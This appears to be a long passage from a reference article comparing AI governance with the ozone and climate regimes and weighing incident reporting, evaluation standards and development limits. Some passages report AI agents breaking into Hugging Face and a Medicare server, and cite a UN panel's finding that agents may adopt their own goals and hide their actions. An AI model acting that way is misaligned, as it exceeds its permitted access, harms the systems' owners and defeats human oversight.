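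Unlike activity on the Moon, AI development takes place on national territory. This makes a global regime less necessary in one respect, because the host government already has police, courts and the power to license. It also makes a regime harder for states to accept. No state lost land it controlled when states renounced sovereignty over the Moon, but a binding rule on AI would limit what a government could allow at home.

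The largest difference is that AI harms are harder to trace to whoever caused them. Canada could trace the debris to Cosmos 954 from a UN launch notice, a fragment with Cyrillic lettering and, eventually, Soviet admissions. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI sent an email. In this respect AI harms are more like damage from small debris than a satellite crash, because the victim may be unable to tell who is responsible. Liability could work for AI only if governments first required developers to keep records of what their agents do and to disclose serious incidents. Even then, it would miss anyone who used a copied model and kept no records.

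## Comparison with climate and ozone governance

Carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whichever country emits it, and the same is true of refrigerant gases and the ozone layer. Largely the same governments began negotiating global limits on both kinds of pollution through the UN, within a few years of each other. They have since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals they agreed to ban, while annual greenhouse gas emissions are roughly 50% higher than in 1990. Comparing the two cases can therefore help show what allows a global regime to succeed.

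### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The first version of the Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

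The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a weight based on how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1, a halon used in fire extinguishers has 10, and a refrigerant called HCFC-22 has 0.055. A hundred tonnes of the halon therefore counts as 1,000, and a hundred tonnes of HCFC-22 as 5.5. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, so officials can check it from factory and customs records without inspecting the equipment that uses the chemicals.

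Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1987, many uses of CFCs still had no good substitute. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if rules created a market. The Montreal Protocol created that market, so the availability of substitutes, a common explanation for the protocol's success, was partly a result of it.

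The United States also had strong reasons to act alone. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States made the cuts, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. The benefit estimates depend heavily on how the agency valued lives saved far in the future, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the benefits were one-fiftieth as large. A treaty added the benefit of other countries' cuts, and American producers wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits.

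The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying products containing CFCs from them. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the restrictions covered a large market from the start. Members could keep trading with a non-member that met the limits and reported its data. Taiwan, which could not join, adopted the limits to protect its exports.

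Members can also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can adopt an "adjustment", which binds all members without ratification. Together with amendments, adjustments turned the original 50% cut into a complete phase-out of CFCs in developed countries by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid their extra costs. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. Members did this in 2016 for HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

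A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, if countries kept to the rules. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although declared production was close to zero. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

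### From binding targets to national pledges

The climate regime also began with a framework treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Its members agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but accepted no binding limits on emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emission limits only for developed countries, which together were to emit about 5% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that restrained the United States without also restraining developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the protocol. Canada, which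 was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of emission credits.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish anyone. These terms brought in China, India and the United States. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, when President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the UNFCCC.

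The UN Environment Programme put global emissions in 2024 at a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It projected warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out all their pledges. Before the Paris Agreement, the projection was 3–3.5°C. The agreement may account for some of the improvement, but falling prices for solar panels and batteries would have helped even without it.

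The latest annual conference, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Governments negotiated for almost 50 hours past the deadline, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The final draft accepted that warming was likely to exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in Dubai three years earlier to move away from them. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected.

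Accounts differ on who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network that favours developing countries' positions, says that the EU threatened to walk out. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency, who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels before the EU raised new objections over trade. The EU said the text weakened earlier commitments. In all these accounts, a determined minority can block a decision, because the UNFCCC's members have never agreed on a general voting rule and so decide by consensus.

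The conference settled many other matters. Hürriyet Daily News reports agreement on 36 agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports 46 decisions, including new arrangements for a fund that helps countries adapt to climate change. But governments could not agree on their programme for cutting emissions or on what national pledges should contain. Chatterjee and Kung explain that both items pass automatically to the next conference, which opens in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

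### Why emissions are harder to cut

Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so limits on them affect power stations, cars, steelworks and home heating. Greenhouse gases come from billions of engines, boilers and farm animals, even though China alone produces about 30% of emissions and the United States about 11%. The Chinese government could order a few chemical plants to close far more easily than it could change how everyone in China travels and heats their home.

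The benefits of a cut in emissions also go mostly to other countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage gains only $19 by preventing it, so it has no self-interested reason to spend $50 on the cut. Much of the benefit comes decades later, too. At a discount rate of 3%, $100 of damage avoided in 50 years is worth about $23 today. The benefits of protecting the ozone layer were also decades away, but they were so large compared with the cost that the delay hardly mattered.

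A better climate treaty might have achieved more. The climate agreements never had the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and economists have proposed climate clubs to fill that gap. But such restrictions are harder to apply to carbon, because almost every traded product takes some fossil fuel to make, whereas customs officers can identify a cylinder of CFCs. The EU has begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods, and developing countries' objections to such measures became part of the dispute in Antalya.

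### How the IPCC works

Governments base their climate negotiations on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies founded in 1988. The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects authors from the nominees. The authors work unpaid and revise their drafts after reviews by other experts and by governments.

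Delegates from the IPCC's member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors attend to keep the wording consistent with the science in the full report. Government approval makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings later, but the process takes time and can lead to cautious wording. It also did not stop President Trump from issuing an order in January 2026 for the United States to leave the IPCC.

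The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 review comments. It was published a little over three years after their first meeting. The whole assessment, with its two companion volumes and a synthesis, took nearly eight years. Even the special report on 1.5°C of warming took nearly three years, from governments' request in December 2015 to publication in October 2018.

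The ozone regime connects scientific advice more closely to decisions than the climate regime does. Its members must review their control measures at least every four years using assessments by expert panels. One of those panels includes industry specialists, who advise on which substitutes are ready, and members can then adjust the measures in response. Climate delegates receive equally serious scientific advice, but each government sets its own emission limits.

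### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Its 40 members come from all the UN's regions and serve for three years in a personal capacity. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

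The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the panel (2026), the report represents a broad consensus of its members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Governments did not approve the text, which saves a great deal of time, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say that it never agreed to it.

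The preliminary report warns that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The panel acknowledged that it could not say with confidence whether AI would raise productivity across whole economies or how far it increases the risk of a deliberate pandemic. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but little evidence about how well they work. That lack of evidence is a concern for any proposal to turn one of them into a global rule.

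The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faces two limits that have no close equivalent in climate science. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot assess much of what the United States and China fear from each other. It also depends on AI companies for evidence. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide on a mountain in Hawaii without data from oil companies. According to the panel, however, AI developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share.

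On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. Its immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. A more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and the brief neither estimates the probability that people will lose control of AI nor makes recommendations. Its strongest argument for international cooperation, as summarised on the panel's page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is that no single company or country sees enough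 incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

### Whether an assessment can keep pace

The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow 35-fold to 512-fold in the three years the IPCC needed for its 2021 science report, and about threefold to eightfold in the year between the panel's annual reports. An IPCC-style cycle would therefore describe systems that nobody used any more, and even an annual report may be well out of date before the next one appears.

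The preliminary report's clearest example of AI systems breaking safety instructions came from laboratory experiments. On 21 July, less than three weeks after the report was published, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident (Monroy, 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*). The panel published its brief on the incident two months later. That is very fast for a UN scientific body, but OpenAI had already paused and resumed some of its training by then.

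Some of the panel's conclusions should last longer than its measurements. A test score from May is a poor guide to the models of November, but the finding that companies control most of the evidence will remain true until a law or an agreement changes it. The panel can also update a brief without waiting for the next annual report. It issued the September brief as an unedited advance version and plans to post revisions alongside the earlier text. This faster process allows less review. The IPCC's 78,000 review comments took a long time to answer, but they caught errors that a few dozen people working for weeks might miss.

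Faster scientific assessment will not help much if nobody has to respond to it. The panel's next annual report is due to inform the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*, but the Dialogue has no limits that it could adjust in response. In this respect AI governance is where climate governance was in 1990, when the IPCC had published its first report but there was no treaty for it to inform.

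### Where AI resembles each problem

| Feature | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI | AI is nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Billions of sources | A few companies, until they publish a model | Ozone |
| Unit | Tonnes weighted by damage to ozone | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Compute, a poor measure of danger | Neither |
| Substitutes | Arrived within years | Improving, but needed across the economy | Exist for some narrow uses | Climate |
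| Timing of harm | Decades | Decades to centuries | Days for an intrusion, unknown for the worst harms | Neither |
| Effect of acting first | Large net gain | Usually a net cost | Gain from some precautions, possible loss of a lead from delay | Depends on the precaution |
| Outside detection | Air samples | Air samples, satellites, fuel statistics | No equivalent | Neither |

American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the preliminary report counts for 2025, and companies made 91% of them. An agreement regulating producers could therefore cover most of the field with few signatories, as the first limits on CFCs did. The comparison no longer holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can make more copies, while buying a refrigerator in 1987 did not give the buyer the means to make more CFCs.

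The lack of a common unit for dangerous AI capabilities is an important obstacle to regulating them. The ozone and climate treaties use common units for different gases, so a government can choose which to cut first and still show its overall progress. There is no accepted way to compare a model's ability to attack computers with its ability to help design a pathogen. Compute is easy to add up, but it doesn't measure either ability.

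Replacing CFCs worked because the new refrigerators kept food just as cold. A comparable substitute in AI would be as useful as a frontier model but lack its dangerous abilities. Task-specific systems can fill this role for some purposes. AlphaFold, for example, cannot write malicious code, and more than 3 million researchers use the protein structures it predicted. But a general-purpose agent that can find software flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit, and customers pay for its generality. DuPont's experience with CFCs suggests that a strict rule might encourage companies to develop safer designs, but AI developers have a less clear path than DuPont, which already knew roughly which chemicals to try.

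AI's harms may arrive much sooner than those of greenhouse gases, so a government that prevents them could see the benefit while still in office. An operator can switch off a model on its own servers and stop the harm at once, which is impossible with gas already in the air. Published weights persist more like CFC-12, which stays in the atmosphere for about a century, although better defences can make an old model less dangerous.

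The largest difference is what a state risks by going first. A country that gave up CFCs early lost some money, and one that cuts emissions early may pay more for energy, but neither step risks giving a rival a military advantage. Slowing AI development might, so it is harder for a state to do alone than cutting emissions. Securing model weights is closer to the American cuts in CFCs, because it protects the state that pays for it.

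In a speech in Barbados on 23 November, the day after the Antalya conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted countries to adopt common terminology and comparable assessments, which would be a start towards a shared unit (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). A year may be enough for a statement of principles. Both atmospheric regimes began with one, but adding binding limits took another two years for ozone and five for climate, and Kyoto took effect seven years after that.

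An AI framework could usefully include Montreal's adjustment procedure from the outset, because if each parliament had to ratify every change to a compute threshold, the new threshold would be obsolete before it applied. Members might require separate majorities among states that host frontier developers and states that don't, as the ozone treaty does for developed and developing countries. A host state could still be outvoted and bound by a limit it had opposed. The United States accepted that risk for refrigerants when its largest refrigerant producer expected to sell the replacements.

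## Which parts of AI governance meet the criteria

The single framework for AI risk that Guterres wants within a year would have to cover very different problems. "AI" is about as broad a category as "chemicals", and it would make little sense to ask whether chemicals as a whole need a global regime. Governments control CFCs through one treaty and chemical weapons through another, and they leave the sale of household bleach mostly to national law. The same AI model may run both a tool that ranks job applicants in Denmark and an agent that breaks into foreign servers. A Danish applicant can sue an unfair employer in a Danish court, but the owner of a hacked server may not know which country to complain to.

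Abecassis thinks AI's many dimensions prevent a unified regime, and most researchers now divide AI governance into parts. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists seven building blocks, including red lines, emergency response and benefit sharing. Klein and Patrick's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists four functions: pooling scientific knowledge, promoting common norms, widening access, and protecting collective security. Dividing by function is useful because one function can meet the criteria when another that concerns the same model does not. For example, states may find it easy to warn each other about a model's misbehaviour but almost impossible to agree on whether anyone may train it.

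### The ratings of Dennis and colleagues

Dennis and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to sort AI issues this way. They used their four factors (cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability) to analyse nine policy areas from the governance of data, compute and models.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of acting internationally |
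|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Making cloud companies check what large customers do | Strong |
| Content provenance | Showing whether AI made an image, video or text | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and sharing reports of harm and near misses | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Setting out how developers find and reduce dangers | Strong |
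| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who may obtain advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Preventing unfair treatment of groups of people | Lower or mixed |

The four factors suggest reasons for most of these results. A label that identifies an AI-generated video is little use if software in other countries can't read it, so content provenance depends heavily on interoperability. Cloud customers can rent computers abroad, so arbitrage is a serious problem for compute-provider oversight. Bias, by contrast, depends a good deal on local populations and discrimination law, and the victims usually live under a government that can act. For the four weaker areas, Dennis and colleagues favour national rules or less internationalisation.

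The result for chip distribution applies only to deciding who gets chips. The states that control the supply use it against their rivals, so they have little wish to share that decision. They might still join a register that records where chips are, so the result is consistent with the central role of chips in most proposals for verification.

These ratings are expert judgements, and other experts might rate differently. All six organisations behind the paper are based in Europe or the United States, and a panel from Kenya or China might well have put more weight on the distribution of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) uses the same four factors, but Stephen Clare worked on both documents, so the shared factors are not independent support.

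Combining several factors also requires deciding how to weight them. Suppose experts score each factor from 0 to 3. One area gets 3 for externalities and 0 for everything else, while another gets 1 for each factor. The second area ranks higher, 4 to 3, even if the externality in the first is a pandemic. The nine areas also leave out a limit on development itself, which advocates say is needed most. A high rating in any area does not guarantee that cooperation would last.

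### From the problem to the form

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) offer a way to infer an institution's form from the problem it addresses. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own interests. Designs differ in who may join, how many issues they cover, how much a central body does, how members control decisions, and how easily members can change or escape the rules. They propose 16 conjectures that connect these choices to features of the problem. The table summarizes the most relevant ones and adds examples from AI.

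| Feature of the problem | Design it favours | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| States are tempted to cheat | Restricted membership, a stronger central body, more issues under one agreement | Limits on training |
| States disagree about how to divide the gains | Wider membership, more issues, flexible terms | Access to chips and models |
| Many states take part | A stronger central body, less control for each member | Incident reports |
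| States cannot see what others are doing | A central body that collects information | Oversight of cloud companies |
| Nobody knows how the problem will develop | Flexible rules, with members keeping more control | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| States do not know who shares their aims | Restricted membership | Exchange of security methods |

Covering more issues makes cheating easier to punish, because members can answer a violation on one issue by withholding something on another. It also helps with disputes over gains, because a state that loses on one issue can win on another. A regime can be made flexible with an expiry date, regular renegotiation, or a clause that lets a member suspend a rule in an emergency.

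The conjectures conflict on the hardest AI problem, limiting training. States would be tempted to cheat on a limit, which favours a small group, but they might also dispute who would gain from it, which favours a large one. Restricted membership also works best when members can keep the benefits to themselves, and it suits containment less well because a state outside the group may have the weakest security.

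Alexander Wendt objected in the same journal issue that a theory of how states designed past institutions is only a limited guide to how they should design new ones. Governments also rarely design institutions from nothing. They may give a task to an existing body because it already has a budget and a building, even if its membership doesn't suit the task. The conjectures are best treated as reasons to start with one design rather than another.

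Dafoe (2022) asks how well an institution fits the externalities it has to manage. He counts security competition between great powers among the hardest dynamics to govern, so even a well-matched institution may fail where that competition is strongest.

### Four institutions for AI

Snidal later applied this kind of thinking to AI with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Their paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, lists eight functions and groups them into four possible institutions.

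A **Commission on Frontier AI** would seek expert consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Its main difficulties would be political interference and too little research to assess. The paper suggests that the commission could publish a research agenda and a common conceptual framework, as the UN-backed biodiversity panel did. It describes the commission's aim as worthwhile in most circumstances but expresses doubt that a body with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus. It suggests that less formal panels might respond faster. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* adds that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than climate change, and more closely tied to national strategy. The UN's scientific panel partly avoids the political problem because governments do not approve its text.

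An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from states' own reports to reviews of national regulators to inspections of data centres. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, already review national systems. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a similar scheme in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules met minimum standards. Members could refuse AI-related imports from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised hardware to them.

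An organisation of this kind faces three main difficulties: states may refuse to take part, standards take a long time to negotiate, and it would be hard to decide which systems the standards should cover. FATF's record on participation is somewhat encouraging. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries on its public lists. Similar pressure over AI might work on countries without frontier developers, but the United States and China could resist it much more easily.

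A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would acquire or develop AI systems and make them available to people whom companies serve badly. A model may work poorly in their language, cost too much, or come with restrictions that prevent local developers from adapting it. More speculatively, access could reward states for accepting safety rules, and experts could use the systems to repair critical infrastructure before attackers gained similar tools. But a model capable of strong defence is probably also dangerous to distribute. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also leaves open whether the Collaborative would promote development effectively where education and infrastructure are poor.

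An AI Safety Project would be a research-only "CERN for AI". Its main difficulties would be access to models and the diversion of researchers from companies.

These institutions would address different dangers. In the paper's mapping, setting standards and helping states apply them makes AI development safer but does not address geopolitical rivalry. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips clearly address rivalry. A government worried mainly about a race could therefore support every proposed international standard and still leave most of that problem unsolved.

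### The criteria applied to each function

The table gives this reference's own assessment of seven functions of AI governance. A "high" rating on the four need criteria means a stronger case for states to govern the function together. On the two feasibility criteria, it means states could fairly easily check compliance or sustain participation.

| Function | Stakes cross borders | No state can secure it alone | Competition deters action | Costs worth sharing | Compliance can be checked | Participation can last | Fitting form |
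|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Duty to notify, a small shared office, open membership |
| Evaluation standards | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Linked national institutes and technical standards |
| Oversight of compute providers | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Agreement among host states, with mutual reviews |
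| Limits on dangerous development | High | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | US–China agreement with inspection, open to other host states |
| Safety research | High | Low | Low | Medium | High | High | Joint fund or project |
| Access for poorer states | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium | Fund or public-private partnership |
| Consumer protection and hiring | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | National law |

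The middle ratings for evaluation standards are the most debatable. A test in one country protects people elsewhere only if someone acts on the result, and a large state can write a good test alone. The clearest advantage of sharing is lower cost, because developers don't have to repeat tests for each government. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists compliance with safety evaluations among the things states can verify now or in the near future. Much of the necessary network also exists already. The national institutes that began joint testing in 2024 now call themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

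Common standards can also do harm. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes that countries recognise each other's rules and review them regularly. But if ten countries accept each other's certificates, a developer can choose the most lenient evaluator. If nine evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models and the tenth misses 40%, developers with something to hide will go to the tenth, so mutual recognition needs checks on the evaluators as well. *Position* warns that expensive standards may shut out small firms and companies from poorer countries, and recommends open standards with low-cost ways to comply.

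Oversight of compute providers rates high on competition because cloud customers can take their business to other countries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that providers have data centres in many countries and that customers can use them remotely. Strict rules in one country, even the United States, could therefore push business elsewhere. The paper suggests a body similar to FATF to align rules and share information, and describes how access to advanced chips could depend on meeting oversight standards. This would give the few states that control the chip supply a way to enforce those standards. Such enforcement relies on what *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls "excludability", meaning that a supplier can prevent someone from using the hardware.

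The participation rating for cloud oversight is only medium because the information is sensitive. A Brazilian company may object if its American cloud provider must tell the US government what the company is computing. India, the United Kingdom and Japan have explored building more computing capacity of their own, and intrusive foreign oversight would give them another reason to do so.

Safety research gets a low rating for "no state can secure it alone" because one country can fund useful work without waiting for others. Pooling would still produce more research and make the results easier to trust. The weakness of access for poorer states is different: donors may lose interest. The poorest countries are also not the only ones that need access. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing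 capacity at about 5%, and proposes that middle-sized economies pool compute, talent and data to build competitive models. The plan is meant to make them independent of foreign suppliers, and a global fund would be poorly suited to that purpose.

A company may sell the same hiring tool in fifty countries, but each country can ban it, fine the seller or require an audit. Hiring tools rate low on participation because governments would gain little from a common rule, and some would have to abandon their own approach to discrimination. Voluntary technical standards could still save companies money without requiring governments to agree on what fairness means.

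### Incident reporting in detail

A reporting rule would be most valuable where only the developer knows what happened. After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a serious leak of personal data. Under the same deadline, Australia would have learned of the breach more than three weeks sooner. The deadline would not have prevented the breach or led OpenAI to record it earlier.

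Governments would first have to decide which incidents to report. They would miss early warnings if they reported only disasters, but requiring a report for every unexpected action by an agent would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Schwab, Gomez and colleagues propose thresholds for identifying incidents that require countries to coordinate containment, mitigation or a shared response.

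Health law offers a usable pattern. After SARS, governments replaced their short list of reportable diseases with four questions about an event: whether it is serious for public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. An AI version could adapt the first three questions to computer systems and replace the fourth with whether people in another country need to act. The Medicare breach would easily have met this test because, although it did little damage, it was unusual, reached a foreign government and required that government to secure its server.

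A shared office could also collect the less urgent reports, with companies' names removed, and look for patterns across countries. The Future Society, which has proposed infrastructure for reporting across borders, thinks coordinated governance is falling behind the growth in incidents. The cost should be modest. In an invented example, 100 urgent notices a year might each take $100,000 of staff time, or $10 million in total. If two of them each prevented $20 million of damage, the system would save four times what it cost, even if the other 98 were useless.

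Countries would gain in different ways. The United States and China both host developers and victims, so each could expect to receive warnings in return for those it sends. Australia hosts few developers and would mostly receive warnings. In return, it could share evidence from its own investigations, because a developer may learn from a victim's computer logs what its agent did after leaving the developer's network.

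Competition is a medium obstacle because a developer that reports incidents may look more careless than a rival that stays silent. A common duty to report reduces that disadvantage if the rival also obeys. Compliance gets only a medium rating because deliberate silence is hard to detect. Victims and employees will expose some concealed incidents, and governments could impose larger penalties for hiding an incident than for causing one. Keeping reports confidential would encourage developers to report honest mistakes and keep attackers from learning about a software flaw before anyone had repaired it.

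Incident reporting can work without perfect compliance, unlike a limit on development. If states report only 60% of serious incidents, other states still know more about those incidents than they would have otherwise. Members still benefit if a few others cheat, so governments can start with whoever is willing. The US–China channel for AI incidents could become part of such a system.

### Limits on development in detail

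Advocates argue that limits on AI development are the part of governance that most needs a global regime, because a sufficiently dangerous model could do irreversible damage everywhere. Experts from several countries, including China, have issued statements calling for coordinated action against misuse and loss of control, and ITU reports that the unofficial dialogues behind these statements have informed official negotiations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

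The limit in this proposal would require more of governments than reporting, which requires them to send information after an event. Under this treaty, foreign officials could stop a company's most valuable project based on a forecast of danger that another expert might dispute. A state that obeyed while its rival trained in secret could also end up worse off than if it had never signed.

A limit can be worth attempting even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose success would bring 1,000 units of benefit and failure would do 10 units of harm, for example because states that complied lost time to one that cheated. If *p* is the chance of success, the attempt is worth making when 1,000*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 1%. If the benefit is only 50, *p* must be above about 17%. Someone who fears human extinction will therefore support negotiations that someone who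 expects ordinary accidents would reject, even if they agree on the chance of success.

An attempt is harder to justify if failure is itself dangerous. A weak treaty could make governments complacent, or an inspection could reveal that a rival was closer than anyone had thought. If success would bring a benefit of 1,000 and failure would do harm of 500, the required chance of success rises to 33%. Advocates can reduce this harm by making each step reversible and having both sides act at the same time.

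The design conjectures favour a small group with strong central monitoring and links to other issues, such as access to chips, so that members have something to withhold from a violator. Uncertainty about AI favours flexible rules, because the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling. But rules that members can tighten easily may be just as easy to loosen when one of them sees a chance to win. Letting a majority tighten the compute limit, but requiring every host state to agree before anyone loosens it, would partly remedy this. Host states might then refuse to join for fear that the limit could never be loosened.

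Emery-Xu and colleagues think some policies would be valuable whichever of three regimes proves most feasible: one that stops advanced AI from spreading, one that relies on verification, or an international monopoly on development. Several functions in the table above would also be valuable under any of the three. Cloud oversight would let governments see who uses large amounts of compute, common evaluations would help them define a dangerous ability, and incident reports would provide evidence of how often safeguards fail.

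These steps would make a limit easier to check, but would do little to make the United States or China want one. Both governments might be more willing to accept a narrower prohibition, such as one on AI systems designed to interfere with the other's nuclear command, since each would fear an accidental war. That prohibition would be no easier to verify than a general limit, because nobody outside the military could see whether such a system existed.

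### One central body or several linked ones

The functions in the table need different members, which is awkward for a single organisation. Incident reporting works best when nearly everyone takes part, while a limit on development would have to begin with two states. An alternative is to keep AI governance as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no overall hierarchy.

Keohane and David Victor (2011) developed the idea for climate policy in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. A regime complex falls between one integrated regime and a set of unconnected arrangements. Climate cooperation takes place through the UN treaties, the Montreal Protocol, development banks and smaller groups of states, among others. They argue that loosely linked bodies can suit different problems better than a single regime and adapt more easily over time. But they would judge any such complex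 by whether its parts are coherent, accountable, clear about their rules, durable, fair, and consistent with scientific knowledge.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares AI governance with other regimes, such as trade, which has a central organisation, and the environment, which is governed by many separate treaties. A central AI body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work. It would help small countries, because a foreign ministry with one AI specialist cannot follow ten negotiations. It might also stop states from "forum shopping", or taking an issue to whichever organisation is likely to give them the answer they want.

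Cihon and Kemp, in *Fragmentation and the Future*, weigh these advantages against the risk of creating a slow and brittle institution and the difficulty of combining demanding rules with wide participation. In both the nuclear and climate regimes, one reluctant state has been able to block consensus. If a single AI organisation handled everything, a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could delay agreement on an uncontroversial scale for rating incidents.

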